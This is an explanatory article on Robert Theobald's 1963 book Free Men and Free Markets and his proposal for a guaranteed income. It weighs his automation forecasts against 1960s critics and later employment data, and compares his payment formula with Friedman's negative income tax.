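# Robert Theobald's Free Men and Free Markets (1963) and Basic Economic Security

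## The book and the income debate of the early 1960s

Robert Theobald's *Free Men and Free Markets* appeared in the United States in 1963. Theobald, a consulting economist, expected computer control of automated machines, which he called cybernation, to eliminate jobs faster than the market could replace them. He concluded that the government should bring everyone's income up to at least a fixed minimum, whether or not they had a job. He called this payment basic economic security.

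A guaranteed income is any scheme in which the state ensures that nobody's income falls below a set level. Several were proposed in the 1960s, and their backers agreed about little else. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, wanted one to shrink the welfare state. James Tobin, also an economist, wanted one because he thought the existing welfare system was breaking down. Theobald started from the premise that jobs were disappearing. That premise set his plan apart, as Peel (1967) pointed out in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, her Library of Congress comparison of the main plans.

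### Theobald and his book

Theobald, the son of a British businessman, was born in Madras on June 11, 1929, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Theobald, Robert*, and moved to England as a boy. He studied economics at Cambridge and later went to Harvard, according to The Seattle Times' *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author* (1999). He did not finish there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald*, an appreciation from 2000, says he dropped out of graduate school and moved to Arizona, and that he preferred the label "radical economist" to "futurist". He made his career as a consultant, lecturer and broadcaster.

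Before *Free Men and Free Markets*, Theobald published *The Rich and the Poor* (1959), on the economics of rising expectations, and *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961). Abundance is also central to the argument of the 1963 book. Theobald used the word to mean the ability to produce more goods and services than people have the money to buy.

*Free Men and Free Markets* began as a nine-chapter essay that filled the May 11, 1963 issue of *The Nation*. The editors presented it as an example of "thoughtful and significant dissent". *This Week in 'Nation' History*, a retrospective the magazine ran fifty years later, quotes the fourth chapter, in which Theobald imagines a twenty-first-century historian who cannot understand why a rich majority tolerated the poverty of a minority it could have supported without harming its own position. Clarkson N. Potter published the essay as a five-dollar hardback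 later in 1963.

A cheaper edition followed in 1965, when Doubleday (1965) advertised the book in its Anchor paperback series at 95 cents. It is unclear whether Theobald revised the text for it. Neither the advertisement nor a library record of the 1965 Anchor edition of *Free Men and Free Markets*, which lists eighteen preliminary pages and 173 pages of text, mentions a revision, but that is weak evidence that there was none. The advertisement does promise "a constitutionally guaranteed income", which is how Theobald was putting it by 1964, while neither of the 1963 passages in The Nation's retrospective mentions the Constitution.

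Theobald spent the next few years campaigning for the idea. In March 1964 he signed the open letter of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless the country changed its economic policies. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington also signed it. Theobald edited the collection *The Guaranteed Income* (1966) and contributed to another Doubleday volume, *Committed Spending* (1968). He died in Spokane, Washington, on November 27, 1999.

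### The texts and their dates

Theobald kept reworking the proposal, so the year of each statement matters, and the evidence for the 1963 version is second-hand. *The Nation* quotes two passages from the book and summarizes the rest sympathetically. A critic in *New Radicalism* (1965), who set out to show that Theobald had misunderstood elementary economics, quotes the Clarkson Potter edition on abundance, individual freedom, and why the government should not interfere in the market. The critic chose these sentences to attack them, so they may not represent the book well, but they do establish some of its wording.

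Theobald's own prose is available in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, an essay published in the magazine *Liberation* in August 1964. It covers much of the same ground as the 1963 book and demands an "absolute constitutional right" to an income. The 1966 collection repeats that demand in words that several later writers quote. Details of how the payment is calculated come mostly from Peel's summary of June 1967, revised in March 1968.

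These accounts sometimes differ. The Nation describes the proposal as an unconditional allotment of funds to all citizens, which sounds like an equal check for everyone. Peel describes a payment that raises a person's income to the floor, so its size depends on their other income. Peel's account is more reliable on this point because she worked through Theobald's figures line by line.

### Jobs, poverty and relief around 1963

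Theobald's readers had recently heard a good deal about wealth and poverty. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that much American production mattered mainly because it kept people employed and paid, and he had looked for another way to get income to them. Harrington's *The Other America* (1962) described a poor minority that had not shared in the general prosperity. In January 1963, four months before *The Nation*'s special issue, Dwight Macdonald reviewed Harrington's book at great length in *The New Yorker* and called for a publicly funded minimum standard of living for every citizen.

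The overall unemployment rate was high by the standards of the time, but it was not climbing. In the 1964 essay, Theobald put it at around or above 5.5 percent for the decade so far, with a recent dip to 5.1 percent. He reported that the rate had reached 17 percent among teenagers in 1963, and 27 percent among Black teenagers. He also reported that Black workers' unemployment rates were regularly more than twice those of white workers, whatever their occupation or schooling.

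He also thought the official count of 3.6 million unemployed was far too low, and estimated that about eight million people were looking for jobs. Part of the difference was people who wanted full-time work but could find only part-time jobs. In 1962 they made up nearly 4 percent of a labor force of some seventy million, or almost three million people. The rest were people who had stopped looking, including at least 350,000 young men by the Secretary of Labor's estimate, and workers in depressed farming and mining districts who were nominally employed but had too little to do. Theobald's figure is therefore his own measure, which adds people with some work to people with none, rather than a correction of the official count.

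Critics of the guaranteed income interpreted the same labor market differently. In *Income Without Work* (1966), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the journalist Henry Hazlitt pointed out that unemployment had averaged slightly under 5 percent over twenty years without growing. Usually, two-thirds of the unemployed had been out of work for no more than ten weeks, and total employment had set a new record nearly every year. Hazlitt's averages and Theobald's breakdown can both be right, since the overall rate can hold steady while the job market is very bad for young people and Black workers. But the breakdown does not establish that machines were the cause. In a statement that Theobald himself quotes, Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz blamed "surging population" along with technology, and the first children of the postwar baby boom were then reaching working age.

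The two sides were closer on the extent of poverty. Theobald counted 38 million poor Americans, almost a fifth of the population. Hazlitt cited the Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 34 million for 1964, or 18 percent. The Social Security Administration's poverty line for that year was $3,130 for a nonfarm family of four and $1,540 for a person living alone. In 1963, when the book came out, the Council was using a round $3,000 for a family. The median family income in 1964 was $6,569, so a family of four at the poverty line had a little less than half the median.

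Public assistance, the means-tested part of American welfare, reached only some of these people. Peel explained that the programs served only the needy aged, the blind, the disabled, and certain families with dependent children. A healthy adult of working age with no children did not qualify, however poor, and a father in steady work at very low wages usually did not either. Spending on public assistance was about $4.7 billion in 1963, by Hazlitt's figures, which is roughly $140 for each of the 34 million. Social Security and other programs paid out much more, but the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that only half of all welfare spending went to people who were poor or would have been poor without it.

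Under a strict needs test, the agency cut a qualifying family's payment by a dollar for every dollar the family earned, so a mother who found a few hours of work ended the month with the same income as if she had not worked.

### Friedman's negative income tax

The withdrawal rate is the share of each extra dollar earned that a family loses through a smaller payment. Under the strict needs test it is 100 percent. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman proposed lowering it by running the payment through the income tax. Under this negative income tax, a family's shortfall below an income threshold is treated as negative taxable income, and the Treasury pays the family a fraction of it. The payment shrinks as the family earns more.

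Peel calculated the scheme's payments for a family of four, using the tax law of the mid-1960s and the 50 percent rate Friedman used as an illustration. The family's exemptions and standard deduction came to $3,000. With no income, the family fell $3,000 short of that amount and received half the shortfall, $1,500. If it earned $1,000, the shortfall was $2,000 and the payment $1,000, for a total income of $2,000. Each dollar earned reduced the payment by 50 cents, so the family's total income rose by 50 cents.

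The economist Moffitt (2003) writes the rule as a formula:

B = G − tY

Here B is the payment, G is the guarantee (what a family with no income receives), t is the withdrawal rate and Y is the family's own income. In Friedman's example, G is $1,500 and t is 0.5. The payment reaches zero when tY equals G, at an income of G/t, or $3,000. Economists call this the breakeven point, and above it the family starts to pay ordinary income tax. The last column of the table keeps the $1,500 guarantee but raises the withdrawal rate to 100 percent, as under the strict needs test.

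| Family's earnings | Payment at 50% | Total income at 50% | Total income at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

At 100 percent the first $1,500 of earnings brings the family nothing.

Tobin's version, published in 1966, guaranteed $400 a person and reduced the payment by one-third of earnings. A family of five would get $2,000 if it had no income and would continue to receive something until it earned $6,000. According to Peel, Tobin estimated the gross cost at $14 billion a year, compared with estimates of $7 billion to $9 billion for Friedman's plan, and still thought $400 was too little.

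The formula also shows why all such plans are hard to design, since none can combine a high floor, a low withdrawal rate and a modest total cost. Friedman's $1,500 is less than half the 1964 poverty line, so a family with nobody able to work would stay very poor. Edward Schwartz, who had proposed a rival plan, complained that Friedman had sacrificed the purpose of the guarantee to preserve the work incentive. If the guarantee rises to the full $3,130 and the withdrawal rate stays at 50 percent, the breakeven point moves to $6,260, just short of the median family income. Close to half the families in the country would then receive payments that the other half had to finance. Withdrawing the payment faster would avoid this, but it would also weaken the incentive to work, as the needs test did.

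Friedman accepted a low guaranteed income. Under his negative income tax, the government would supplement what the poor could earn. He hoped the scheme would eventually replace public housing, farm price supports, unemployment insurance and old-age insurance, and he was content to leave special hardship to private charity.

Theobald gave up the low withdrawal rate. In the illustration that Peel reports, a family lost 90 cents of every dollar it earned. A rate that high gives people little incentive to take a job, but Theobald did not expect there to be enough jobs to take. Both men disliked government intervention in the market, and Theobald was anxious that nobody should confuse them. In a passage that Peel quotes, he wrote that his own aim was to "move forward into a new societal order".

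## The argument that automation would break the link between jobs and income

Donald Michael had already used the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. Theobald adopted it because he thought "automation" described something much less powerful. In his 1964 essay, Theobald illustrated automation with the making of an engine block. A piece of metal goes in at one end of a line of machines and comes out at the other as a finished block, with nobody touching it. The line is fast but inflexible, which limits how many people it can replace. Cybernation puts a computer in control of the machines. Theobald expected such systems to adapt to almost any routine task, with a few people at computers running them.

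His argument from cybernation to a guaranteed income has five steps:

1. Computer-controlled machines will take over all repetitive work, mental as well as physical.
2. No feasible rate of economic growth will create enough jobs for the people they displace.
3. The economy can already produce some $60 billion more in goods and services than people have the money to buy.
4. Most people depend on a job for their income.
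5. People therefore need some other source of income.

Few people would dispute the fourth step. Theobald's critics in the 1960s mostly went after the first three.

### How much work the machines were doing

Theobald thought the change would come "in the relatively near future". He repeated an estimate by "some authorities" that conventional work might eventually need only 10 percent of the labor force, or even 2 percent, but he did not name the authorities or give a year. He also made the more testable prediction that a large proportion of the Americans born in the fifties and sixties had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job.

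The essay has many figures on unemployment but none on how many jobs computers had eliminated. Other writers tried to supply such figures. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that ten men could now make as many automobile motor blocks as 400 men had made in 1954. He also noted that output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1963.

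The motor blocks are an extreme case and a poor guide to the rest of the industry. In August 1965 a writer in The New York Review of Books cited union economists who said that the automobile industry had made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955, with 17 percent fewer workers. By those figures, output per worker rose about 2.4 percent a year across the industry, compared with a fortyfold gain over ten years in making motor blocks. Theobald also used a motor-block line as his own example of the older, inflexible automation.

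The 3.6 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks. It covers only three years of recovery from a recession, when companies typically get more work out of their existing staff. The New York Review writer put the average since the war at 3 percent and attributed much of the improvement to farming, which surplus workers had left for factories. In manufacturing, output per man-hour had grown by 2.5 percent a year.

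The same writer looked for signs that computers were about to run production, and found few. The Department of Labor had studied the country's thirty-six largest industries and expected no computerization in sixteen of them over the coming decade. Six more could use computers only in their offices. Fourteen could use them to control production, but eight of these, such as petroleum refining, already used very little labor. A survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, whose agencies were among the heaviest users of computers, found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years, and that about thirty at most had lost their jobs. The federal government was expanding at the time, so it could easily move people to other work, which a shrinking company might not have been able to do.

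### Whether growth could supply the jobs

In the 1963 essay, as The Nation quotes it, Theobald wrote that unemployment had to rise and that "no conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result." This is partly a claim about arithmetic. If each worker produces 3 percent more every year, the economy has to grow by about 3 percent just to keep the same number of people busy. It has to grow faster still if the labor force is expanding, though a little less fast if working hours are getting shorter:

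g = p + n − h

Here g is the growth in output that keeps the unemployment rate steady, p is the growth in output per man-hour, n is the growth of the labor force, and h is the rate at which average working hours fall.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reasoned this way in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Congress had created the commission in August 1964, largely because people feared that technology was causing unemployment. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. For the next several years, the commission expected output per hour (p) to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force (n) by about 1.9 percent, while hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. The economy would therefore have to grow by a little over 4 percent a year before unemployment could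 fall.

People on both sides of the debate made similar estimates of how many new jobs the country needed each year. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, which blamed the new technology, calculated that it needed 2.1 million to offset rising productivity and another 1.5 million for young people entering the labor force. The writer in The New York Review of Books, who thought automation was a distraction, put the first figure at two million and the second at the same 1.5 million. They disagreed about why the jobs had not appeared. Commentary's article argued that output was growing too slowly to keep up with the machines, while the New York Review writer argued that the Eisenhower administration had held back the economy.

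Growth of 4 percent is conceivable, so Theobald overstated his case. But he had some reason for pessimism, since the commission itself admitted that the American economy had seldom, if ever, sustained growth above 3.5 percent.

Theobald also worried that growth would create the wrong jobs. Machines were becoming more skilled, he wrote, and a person now needed at least a high school diploma to compete with them, yet as many as 30 percent of students were on course to drop out. If this mismatch was already the main cause of unemployment, joblessness should have become more concentrated among unskilled workers and in declining regions. Solow tested this in a series of lectures in 1964. According to the New York Review, he found that regional differences had not widened during the 1950s, and that unemployment was divided among occupations as before. Unskilled people were much more likely to be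 out of work, but that had also been true before computers arrived.

### Sixty billion dollars of missing output

The journalist Nat Hentoff took up Theobald's plan in *Is There a New Radicalism?* (1965), an essay for *Partisan Review*, and dismissed full employment as an "illusory goal". The economist Stephen Rousseas went back to Theobald's book for his reply, *New Radicalism*, in the next issue.

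According to Rousseas, the book gives two pieces of evidence that "abundance has arrived", the country's farm surpluses and its ability to produce more than $60 billion in additional goods and services with existing plants and equipment. In 1964, Theobald added that this unused potential had existed for eight years. He also predicted that the country's capacity would keep growing, by at least $30 billion a year at first and by $150 billion a year at the end of the century.

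Rousseas replied that Theobald did not know what economists meant by scarcity. Economists call resources scarce when they have alternative uses, so that a society has to decide how to allocate them. Rich societies have to make this decision as much as poor ones do, even if no one is going hungry. Rousseas blamed the farm surpluses on the Senate, where every state has two votes regardless of its population. He argued that the country was putting too many scarce resources into farming for political reasons, so the surpluses did not show that scarcity had ended.

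Rousseas was right about the word "abundance", but this barely weakens Theobald's argument, because Theobald was using the word in his own sense. In 1963 people were going without things that the economy could easily have made for them.

The more serious objection is that every slump leaves productive capacity unused. For Rousseas, the $60 billion was only the gap between what the economy produced and what it could have produced at full employment. By Theobald's test, the United States would have been most abundant at the low point of the Great Depression, when that gap was widest.

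Theobald's figures fit this explanation fairly well. National output was roughly $600 billion a year and about 70 million people had jobs, so the average worker produced about $8,500 a year. Producing another $60 billion at that rate would take about seven million workers, close to the eight million people Theobald thought were looking for work. The match is rough, because people already working short hours would have produced some of the extra output. Still, it suggests that the missing output and the missing jobs were largely the same problem. If people had been given the money to buy the goods, companies would have had to hire many of the unemployed to make them. Theobald's conclusion holds only if machines could have filled the orders without the extra workers, and the $60 billion figure doesn't show that they could.

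One way to settle the matter is to increase spending, which the federal government did with tax cuts and other measures from early 1964. By the time the commission finished its report two years later, unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent and people were starting to worry about inflation. That is how an economy behaves when it has been short of demand. If the economy could have produced "effectively unlimited quantities" of goods and services, as Theobald said cybernation would allow, prices should not have become a concern so soon.

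Rousseas concluded that the government could achieve full employment at any rate of growth if it had the will, and that its failure to do so was political. He thought technological change would benefit everyone once there was full employment.

### Hidden unemployment and shorter hours

In an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, Hazlitt argued that the fear of permanent technological unemployment was an old mistake. He wrote that people had been predicting it since the Industrial Revolution, and that the record employment of the postwar years was only the latest refutation. He was criticizing the 1966 collection that Theobald edited, but Theobald had already partly answered this objection in his 1964 essay.

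Theobald argued that official unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, most of whom he thought would never return. An older man calls himself retired and then cannot take a job without affecting his Social Security. A younger man goes on relief, and its conditions change his life so much that he finds it very hard to get off. Theobald therefore thought the recent fall in unemployment mostly showed that people had given up looking.

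This is a good reason to be careful with the unemployment rate, but it does not explain Hazlitt's other figure, because the number of people with jobs does not rise when someone else stops looking for one. However, total employment tends to set records in any country with a growing population, so Hazlitt's figure is weak evidence too. The share of the population with a job is a better measure because it avoids both problems.

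Hazlitt also asked why less work should mean fewer workers. If the economy could produce everything people wanted in half the time, he asked, why should half the population work forty hours a week to support the other half in idleness, when everyone could work only in the mornings?

Americans had already taken some of the gains from technology as shorter hours. The commission reported that the average worker put in 2,662 hours in 1909 and 1,999 in 1964, a drop of a quarter, although most of it came before 1947. But Hazlitt's solution works only if hourly pay rises enough for people to live on half a week's work. It also assumes that the people without jobs can do the jobs that remain. A high school dropout cannot take over part of an engineer's job, and Theobald worried most about dropouts.

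### The commission's answer, and the horses

The commission rejected the view that the country would soon be so productive that paid employment would become obsolete. It found that technological change had sped up somewhat in recent decades, but without a sharp break, and it did not expect one in the next ten years. Recent inventions had taken about fourteen years to go from basic discovery to commercial use, and needed perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Any invention that was going to transform employment by 1976 should therefore already have been visible in 1966.

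"Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote. It thought technology strongly influenced who became unemployed, while the total number depended mainly on overall spending. The effect on particular groups of workers could be severe. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, and many of those who left went from rural poverty to urban ghettos. But the commission calculated that overall unemployment would not have risen between 1953 and 1960 if the economy had grown by 0.4 percentage points more each year. It blamed that rise on "passive public policy."

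Although the commission rejected Theobald's forecast, it recommended a form of guaranteed income, an income floor for families, along with public jobs for people who could not find other work.

In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the commission had missed the real problem, which he illustrated with horses. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, and until then their numbers had been rising while their working hours fell. A National Horse Commission in 1907, he argued, would have used these trends to calculate how much demand had to grow to keep every horse employed. After trucks and tractors arrived, output per horse soared because farms were producing more with fewer horses, and "no amount of deficit spending" could have saved the horses' jobs.

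The argument depends on whether employers will still need people for some kinds of work. Higher total spending creates work for whoever or whatever can do it most cheaply, and the full-employment policies of the 1960s depended on that often being a person. If machines became cheaper than people at nearly everything, more spending would mainly enrich the machines' owners. The economist David Ricardo had reached a similar concern in 1821, after first believing that machinery would benefit all classes.

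The reviewer did not claim that American workers were already being replaced as horses had been, and the evidence at the time suggests that they were not. Rousseas pointed out that real wages had kept pace with productivity for sixty-five years. Labor's share of total output had stayed remarkably stable and had recently risen slightly. The horse argument shows that the commission's remedy could fail some day, but it is no reason to think the remedy was failing in 1966.

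### The forecast and what happened

Unemployment continued to fall after the commission reported, and averaged 3.5 percent in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share of adults who were working or looking for work rose over the same period. If Theobald had been right that unemployment was falling mainly because discouraged people had stopped looking for work, that share should have gone down.

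The war in Vietnam helped reduce unemployment by increasing government spending and taking young men out of the civilian labor force. Military orders create jobs just as other orders do, so this supports the economists who said that more demand would reduce unemployment. It is weaker evidence about whether a peacetime government would have spent enough.

Some people still struggled to find work during the boom. The Ripon Society (1969), a group of liberal Republicans, noted that Theobald had predicted jobs would become so scarce that people would pay their employers, while the country had a serious shortage of skilled workers. But it added that there were not enough jobs for people with little education and no strong union. Theobald was closer to the truth about this group than about the labor force as a whole.

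*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, the same as when the commission was finishing its report. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from around 70 percent in the late 1960s to around 80 percent in 2025, mostly because more women took paid jobs. Among men of the same ages, the share fell from well over 90 percent to about 86 percent. Theobald might have seen this fall as evidence of the discouraged workers he expected, but illness, early retirement and the decline of particular industries could also explain it, and the figure alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

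*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs that companies had attributed to AI, which came to 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That is only about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 170 million, but it is probably a bad measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may simply not replace people who leave, and the commission had warned in 1966 that job losses of this kind are hard to see in the statistics. Hiring had in fact stalled by November 2026. Goldman also thought AI was reducing employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service. These are all services, which Rousseas had expected to be harder to automate.

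Theobald predicted that unemployment would rise whatever the rate of growth, and within three years this proved wrong. His prediction about people born in the fifties and sixties was also wrong, since the great majority of them have spent most of a working life in ordinary jobs. The estimate of 10 or 2 percent has no date, so low unemployment in 1969 or 2026 shows only that it had not come true by then.

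Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, complained that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" in 1949, and that seventeen years later people still expected it in the near future. This is a fair reason to distrust the people making the predictions, but repeated false alarms do not settle what more capable machines will do. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) accepted that technology had eliminated jobs rather than work in the 1960s, and noted that economists disagreed about whether this would continue.

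The case for another source of income rested on existing poverty among working households as well as on the forecast. By the commission's count, about half of the Americans below the poverty level in 1963 lived in households where the breadwinner had a full-time job.

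## Basic economic security as a right and as a payment

Theobald intended basic economic security for people in low-paid work as well as people without jobs. In the 1966 version, every American citizen would qualify, as would anyone who had lived in the country for five consecutive years. They would not have to be old, disabled or looking for work. In his 1964 essay, Theobald promised the income to every individual in the United States, so the five-year rule may have been added later.

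### A right that no court could suspend

The strictest part of the proposal, also in the 1964 essay, was that no government agency, court or other organization could suspend or limit the payments. Theobald reasoned, in a passage from the 1966 collection that Hazlitt quotes, that a government able to withdraw a person's income could deprive that person of "liberty and even, in effect, of life itself."

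This danger grows as jobs disappear. Someone who offends an employer can look for another one, but someone who lives on a government payment has no other source of income. Theobald thought a guaranteed income would also protect dissenters, who always suffer for disagreeing with the people around them. His argument already applied to families on relief in 1963, whose income depended on officials' decisions about their property and private lives. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that officials had to offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. Theobald's rule went further, because officials could not take away the income even after a hearing.

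The rule's weak point is that the size of the payment depends on a person's other income, which somebody has to determine. An official who cannot suspend a payment can still conclude that a recipient earned more than she reported. Hazlitt predicted that the government would have to investigate claims one by one, much as it did for relief. An equal payment to everyone would give officials less to decide, but the government would have to raise far more money.

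Theobald was calling the income an "absolute constitutional right" by August 1964, but the phrase may not have been in the 1963 book. Rousseas, who used the original edition, described an income given "as a matter of right" and did not mention the Constitution there. *If The Goods Have Ceased to be Urgent, Where is the Fraud?* (Kornbluh, 2004), a draft conference paper, describes the book as a call for a constitutionally secured income, but it cites the later paperback, which Theobald may have revised. The evidence therefore supports the claim that he proposed the income as a right in 1963, but not that he called it an absolute constitutional right before 1964.

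### Whose earnings pay for the right

Hazlitt thought the word "right" hid what the plan would do. He argued that one person's right always puts an obligation on someone else. A debtor has to repay a creditor, and everyone has to respect a homeowner's claim to a house. In his view, if people have a right to an income even when they refuse to work, others have to earn more than they need so that the government can take the surplus.

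This does not show that such a right is impossible. Criminal defendants have a right to a jury, which costs taxpayers money and forces jurors to give up their time. Hazlitt's creditor also relies on courts that other people pay for. Hazlitt had to show that this particular obligation is unfair, and his best example is the able-bodied person who turns down work while a neighbor in an unpleasant job pays the tax.

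Theobald's answer, as Peel reports it, began with Thomas Jefferson's belief that a man could be free only if he could support himself from his own land. There was no longer land for everyone, so Theobald claimed that people needed a right to what the machines produced instead. If machines did nearly all the work, the payment would come mostly out of their output, and Hazlitt's defense of workers would apply to few people. But there were still many workers in the 1960s. Hazlitt pointed out that nearly 80 percent of personal income tax revenue came from net income of $6,000 or less, and he was right about who would have paid for the plan at the time.

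### Why Theobald wanted free markets

Theobald paired the right with free markets because he thought government control of the economy was another threat to freedom. In a passage Rousseas quotes, he warned that any attempt to provide for people by controlling the market would fail and "restrict individual freedom rather than advance it." Cash would let people choose what to buy, and companies could still decide what to make and how many workers to hire. Theobald also thought that a government determined to find everyone a job would have to intervene more and more as machines improved. It would have less reason to pursue that goal if people could live without jobs.

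By 1964 Theobald wanted many rules for his free market. Sellers would have to refund some multiple of the price when a product did not live up to their claims, serve every customer, and face penalties for deliberately misleading people. He also wanted medical care for everyone regardless of income, and a salary for students, possibly starting at age fourteen. Rousseas called him "an economic conservative". That description fits the passages Rousseas quotes from the book much better than it fits his 1964 essay.

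### How the payment worked

The calculation started from the personal exemption, the part of a taxpayer's income that the government does not tax. According to Peel, Theobald thought exemptions should cover a reasonable standard of living, as they had before wartime taxes and inflation eroded them. Theobald first proposed $1,000 for each adult and $600 for each child, and had raised these amounts to $1,050 and $650 by the time Peel described the plan in 1967. If a family's income was below its exemptions, the government would pay the whole difference in weekly payments, recalculated once a year.

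A couple with two children would be guaranteed $3,400, a little above the 1964 poverty line. A person living alone would get $1,050, about a third below the line for one person. The single person's amount is hard to reconcile with Theobald's promise of enough to live with dignity, and he regarded the amounts as minimum subsistence. He wanted them to rise by at least 5 percent a year to keep up with prices and productivity, which would double them in about fourteen years.

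Theobald expected the payments to gradually replace Social Security, unemployment compensation, public assistance, stamp plans and housing subsidies. Most families on public assistance would have gained, since those with dependent children received an average of only $420 a person. But blind recipients averaged $1,105, so some would have lost money.

People with private income, from either work or assets, would also receive a premium. Theobald set it at 10 percent of that income for illustration. He thought it would make the plan fairer and easier for the public to accept. If G is the family's floor and P is its private income, then for any P below G:

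Payment = G − P + 0.10P = G − 0.90P

Total income = G + 0.10P

In Peel's example, a couple with two children has $2,000 of private income. The government pays $1,400 to bring the family up to $3,400 and adds a premium of $200, for a total income of $3,600.

| Private income | Theobald's payment | Total under Theobald | Total under Friedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,400 | $3,400 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
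| $2,000 | $1,600 | $3,600 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $700 | $3,700 | $3,000 |

Theobald's plan leaves the family better off at each of these incomes, but its 90 percent withdrawal rate gives the family much less reason to earn. Each extra $1,000 the family earns raises its total income by $100, compared with $500 under Friedman's plan.

Peel does not explain what happens to the premium above the floor. If the premium stopped at the floor, a family earning exactly $3,400 would have $3,740, and one more dollar of earnings would cost it $339. If everyone kept the premium, a family on the median income of $6,569 would collect $657 that it hardly needed. The simplest solution is to continue reducing the payment by 90 cents for each dollar earned, so that it reaches zero at $3,400 ÷ 0.90, or about $3,778, with no sudden loss. This would turn the plan into a negative income tax with a high floor and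 a very high withdrawal rate. Theobald later accepted that some negative income tax proposals achieved the premium's purpose less clumsily.

### Committed spending and the cost

Theobald also proposed a second, higher payment for middle-income people who lost their jobs. He apparently called it committed spending, the title of the 1968 volume he contributed to. Rousseas mentions a guaranteed income for the middle classes that would go up whenever the basic payment did, but he gives no amount, and Peel leaves it out of her summary.

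Theobald might have wanted a payment based on people's previous position because a family used to living on $8,000 could not keep up its mortgage on $3,400. But such a payment fits badly with his principle that the floor should apply equally to everyone. Rousseas complained that Theobald's proposals would preserve the gap between the poor and the middle class.

Hazlitt found the plan's supporters either vague or silent about who would pay. Theobald's 1966 collection did include some cost estimates. A floor of about $3,000 for a family of four would cost $11 billion a year, about $4,000 would cost $23 billion, and $5,000 would cost $38 billion. Peel attributes these figures to Schwartz, who made them for his own plan. Theobald's proposed floor of $3,400 lies between the first two, which suggests a cost of very roughly $16 billion, or nearly a third of federal personal income tax revenue in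 1966. This estimate leaves out committed spending and the revenue the government would lose by raising everyone's exemptions.

Hazlitt objected that the estimates assumed people would go on earning as much as before. If all 34 million poor Americans had lived in families of four and stopped earning entirely, the payments would have come to about $29 billion. People just above the poverty line might also have stopped working, which would have raised the cost further.

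Ending other programs would have recovered some of the money, including $4.7 billion a year of public assistance. Hazlitt doubted that those programs would end. Supporters of Social Security and unemployment insurance had promised in the 1930s that these would replace older programs, yet spending on public assistance had grown about sevenfold since 1936. Prices had more than doubled over that time, so the real increase was closer to threefold, but the older programs had still not been replaced.

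### The worker earning $2,500

Hazlitt tested the idea of a guarantee with the example of a married man with two children who earns $2,500 a year from unpleasant, irregular work. The government sends him $630 to bring him up to the poverty line of $3,130. He is happy for a day, and then realizes that he could quit and still receive $3,130.

Theobald's premium changes this result only slightly. With a floor of $3,400, the man has $3,650 if he works, so he would lose only $250 by quitting. At the federal minimum wage of $1.25 an hour, it took 2,000 hours to earn $2,500. He would therefore gain 12.5 cents for each hour he worked, and bus fares could use up much of that. Critics cited by Peel complained that plans like this would tax the poor at higher rates than multimillionaires. The top income tax rate was 70 percent from 1965.

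If the man quit, he would lose $250, but other people would lose $2,250, because the government would pay his family $3,400 instead of $1,150. Together, these losses equal the $2,500 of work that nobody would be doing any more.

When jobs are scarce, however, someone else who needs the work takes the man's place, so the country loses no output. The government pays more to his family but less to his replacement's. The weak incentive to work then does little harm and may even help to share out the remaining jobs. A 90 percent withdrawal rate is defensible only under these conditions, and the fall in unemployment after 1963 suggests that they did not exist across the labor market as a whole. William Vogt, a contributor to Theobald's own 1966 collection, wrote that millions of service jobs were unfilled. He thought that people who expected others to work by choice "seem to have lived sheltered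 lives."

Hazlitt went too far when he concluded that the unpleasant jobs would not get done, because employers could have offered more money for them. If the man's pay had doubled to $5,000, working would have left him about $1,600 better off before tax. But many employers could not have afforded such a raise, and the others would probably have raised their prices.

### A modern trial of unconditional cash

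*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how people responded to an unconditional income. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 at recruitment, and their average household income had been about $29,900, so the larger payment increased it by around 40 percent.

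Vivalt and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025 and again in January 2026. In the September version, the payments reduced labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners reduced their hours by about as much. Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than in the control group. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

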